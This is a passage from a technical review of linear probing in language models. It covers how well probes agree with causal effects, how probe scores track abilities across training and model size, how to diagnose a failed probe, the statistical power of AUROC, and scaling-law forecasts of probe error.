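A probe's direction can also mix features that affect the output with features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and by effect on the output, and the two rankings shared only about 12% of their features. Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed up to 6%, and removing as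 many random features changed 1%.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-1B, removing features that contributed only to the probe never changed the model's top prediction, while removing features that contributed only to the output always did. This is partly expected, because the features were chosen by their estimated contribution to the probe or the output. But it confirms that a probe can succeed using features that have no effect on the model's answer.

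### Probes and answers over training

A probe on an early checkpoint might predict a later ability if it could read information before the model could use it. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) found that, on all eight of its hard arithmetic tasks and at every model size, a probe could identify the correct output token at checkpoints where the model couldn't yet produce it. But the probe was trained on the correct answers, so the probe itself may have learned part of the task.

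Ravulapalli and Chadha found no such lead on name–task prompts. In Pythia-1.4B, the accuracy of the probe and of the model's answers began to rise at about the same time. The estimated lag was a factor of 1.15 in training steps, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.6. The probe was already more accurate than chance at the first checkpoint, so they couldn't tell exactly when its rise began. By the end, the probe's accuracy was 97% and the model's was 61%.

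Probe scores and answer accuracy also change together in some comparisons between model sizes. One comparison covered 27 exam subjects and 37 models from eight open families. In subjects where the models' answers improved abruptly from one size to the next, probe scores tended to change at the same point. Probes could read the information at relatively earlier layers, while the layer where they scored highest moved deeper. In subjects where answers improved smoothly, probe scores followed accuracy less consistently. A rising probe score therefore does not reliably predict a new ability.

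### Rival explanations of a failed probe

Elazar and colleagues write in passing that if a probe scores no better than chance, the model can't be using the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) is more careful, calling the failure of every attempted probe strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. How strong the evidence is depends on what the researchers have tried.

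| Possible reason for the failure | Cheapest test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few probe labels | retrain on a quarter and a half of the labels | the score is still rising |
| Wrong layer or token | train on other layers and tokens | another position works |
| Non-linear encoding | add one hidden layer to the probe | held-out scores improve |
| Unfamiliar format | rewrite the examples in a layout common in the model's training text | the score rises |
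| Too little exposure | score common and rare examples separately | only the common ones work |
| No concept | compare the probabilities the model gives to both versions of each example | the model is also at chance, and the tests above find nothing |

The first three tests need no new labels. Varying the label count before adding a hidden layer makes sense, because a non-linear probe has more weights to estimate and could fail for the same reason as the linear one. With small label counts, researchers should average over several random draws, since a single draw can easily reverse the order.

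Non-linear probes sometimes find more than linear ones. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a kernel probe, a type of non-linear classifier, that recovered sentence structure better than linear probes in several languages. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures the gap between a non-linear readout and the model's own output matrix, and treats a large gap as a sign of non-linear encoding. A concept stored linearly along a direction that the output matrix ignores would also produce a large gap, so the non-linear readout should be compared with a trained linear probe.

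A linear probe can also fail because researchers described the concept in the wrong terms. In a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes failed when researchers labelled each square as black, white or empty, but worked when the labels showed whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

The model's own probabilities are a useful check because they need no probe. If a small model reliably gives the true statement a higher probability than the false one, it must have relevant information somewhere. All 25 models in Li and Kim's study of grammar passed a test of this kind, including small ones on which probes did poorly. A model that fails the test might still have the information, because probes in *Legible Failures* were often right when the model was wrong.

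Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, reports a null result that is better evidence about the method than about the model. Sion tested whether a probe could read, from a model's activations, the path the model didn't choose in a simple symbolic world. The probe identified the path correctly in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline given the text and the model's choice. Because the activations come from that same text, such a large shortfall suggests a problem with the probe or the place where it read. In a follow-up with better-matched examples, accuracy was 52.1%, not significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.18). Although the probe passed its positive controls (tests on information known to be present), Sion concludes only that this probe didn't find the unchosen path.

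The test set may also be too small. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use the fact that a probe with no signal has an AUROC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

√[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊n₋)]

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative test examples. With 50 of each, this is 0.058, so an AUROC of 0.55 is within one standard deviation of chance. They recommend reporting such a result as "underpowered" and not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

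Hai and Li also show that if only a share α of the examples contain any sign of the concept, a probe's error (1 − AUROC) can't fall below (1 − α)²/2, even if the probe separates those examples perfectly. The same formula applies to a model that has learned only a share α of the facts. The highest possible AUROC is 0.755 at α = 0.3 and 0.55 at α = 0.05.

### A worked case: AUROC 0.55 with 200 labels

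Suppose a team trains a last-token probe for truth on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 200 labels and gets an AUROC of 0.55. Wu and Wei fitted a half-way point of 1,788 labels for this model and a steepness of 0.61, and the probe's floor is about 0.26. The label law then gives

share of the distance remaining = 1 / [1 + (200 / 1,788)^0.61] = 0.79

probe error = 0.26 + (0.50 − 0.26) × 0.79 = 0.45

The expected AUROC is 0.55, the same as the team found. CC++ learns more slowly on this model, so its expected AUROC is only 0.51. The table extends the last-token probe calculation to more labels and to Qwen2.5-7B, where the size law gives a floor of about 0.12.

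| Probe labels | Expected AUROC, 0.5B | Expected AUROC, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 20,000 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| No limit | 0.74 | 0.88 |

With 200 labels to train the probes, the concept seems to be present in the 7B model but missing from the 0.5B model. With enough labels, probes would read it from both, though less accurately from the smaller model.

An AUROC of 0.55 on a test set of 100 examples is slight evidence that the probe can read the concept. That score is about 1.4 times as likely if the true AUROC is 0.55 as it is if the probe has no signal. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 820 examples to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 0.55 from guessing.

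An AUROC still at 0.55 with 20,000 labels would be much more informative. It would be 0.15 below the law's prediction of 0.70, while the largest error in Wu and Wei's fit of this probe was 0.092. The team could then check the layer, token and format, and whether the test facts are too obscure for such a small model.

These constants apply to truth in Qwen2.5, and a team studying a new concept won't know the constants for that concept. The number of labels a probe needs to get half-way to its floor could be very different. For CC++ on the 0.5B model, the law gives about 160 labels for prompt injection and 4,900 for truth. With 200 labels, the probe would have covered more than half the distance for prompt injection and 4% for truth. The team therefore has to measure part of the learning curve before it can interpret a low score.

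### From small models to large ones

Within a family, probe errors on small models can give a reasonable forecast of the error on a larger one. The forecast is less reliable with fewer labels. When Wu and Wei predicted probe errors on the 32B and 72B Qwen2.5 models from the three smallest, 68% of their predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error at the largest label count, but only 39% were across the whole learning curve. The laws also fit the share of positives a probe misses when it may flag only 1% of negatives. This miss rate matters more than AUROC for a monitor that reads millions of messages, but Wu and Wei didn't test forecasts of it on larger models.

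A null result on a small model doesn't carry over to larger models. In *Legible Failures*, probes on Pythia-410M and Qwen2.5-0.5B did no better than guessing on the models' errors, while probes on most larger models did better than guessing. The null result may not be reliable even for the small models, because each probe trained on only 400 prompts, or 16 for each of the 25 tasks.

The gap between a probe and a model's answers also doesn't change steadily with model size. The table shows how often probes were right when the model was wrong; guessing would score 0.125.

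| Family | Smallest to largest | Probe accuracy on the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B | 0.08, 0.24, 0.64, 0.53, 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B | 0.09, 0.34, 0.22, 0.28 |

The models made errors on different prompts, and a stronger model's remaining errors may be harder, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of size. But a forecast based only on the first three Pythia models would have been poor for the fourth and fifth.

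Causal results are just as hard to transfer between models. Ravulapalli and colleagues steered models along the probe's direction at a fixed layer and strength. This repaired 25–59% of errors in four Pythia models, but at most 19% in four models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters from other families. Steering towards the correct answer repaired only 13–38% of errors in the non-Pythia models, so much of the shortfall came from where and how the team intervened. To claim that a large model uses a concept, researchers need to find a suitable layer in that model and repeat the causal test there.
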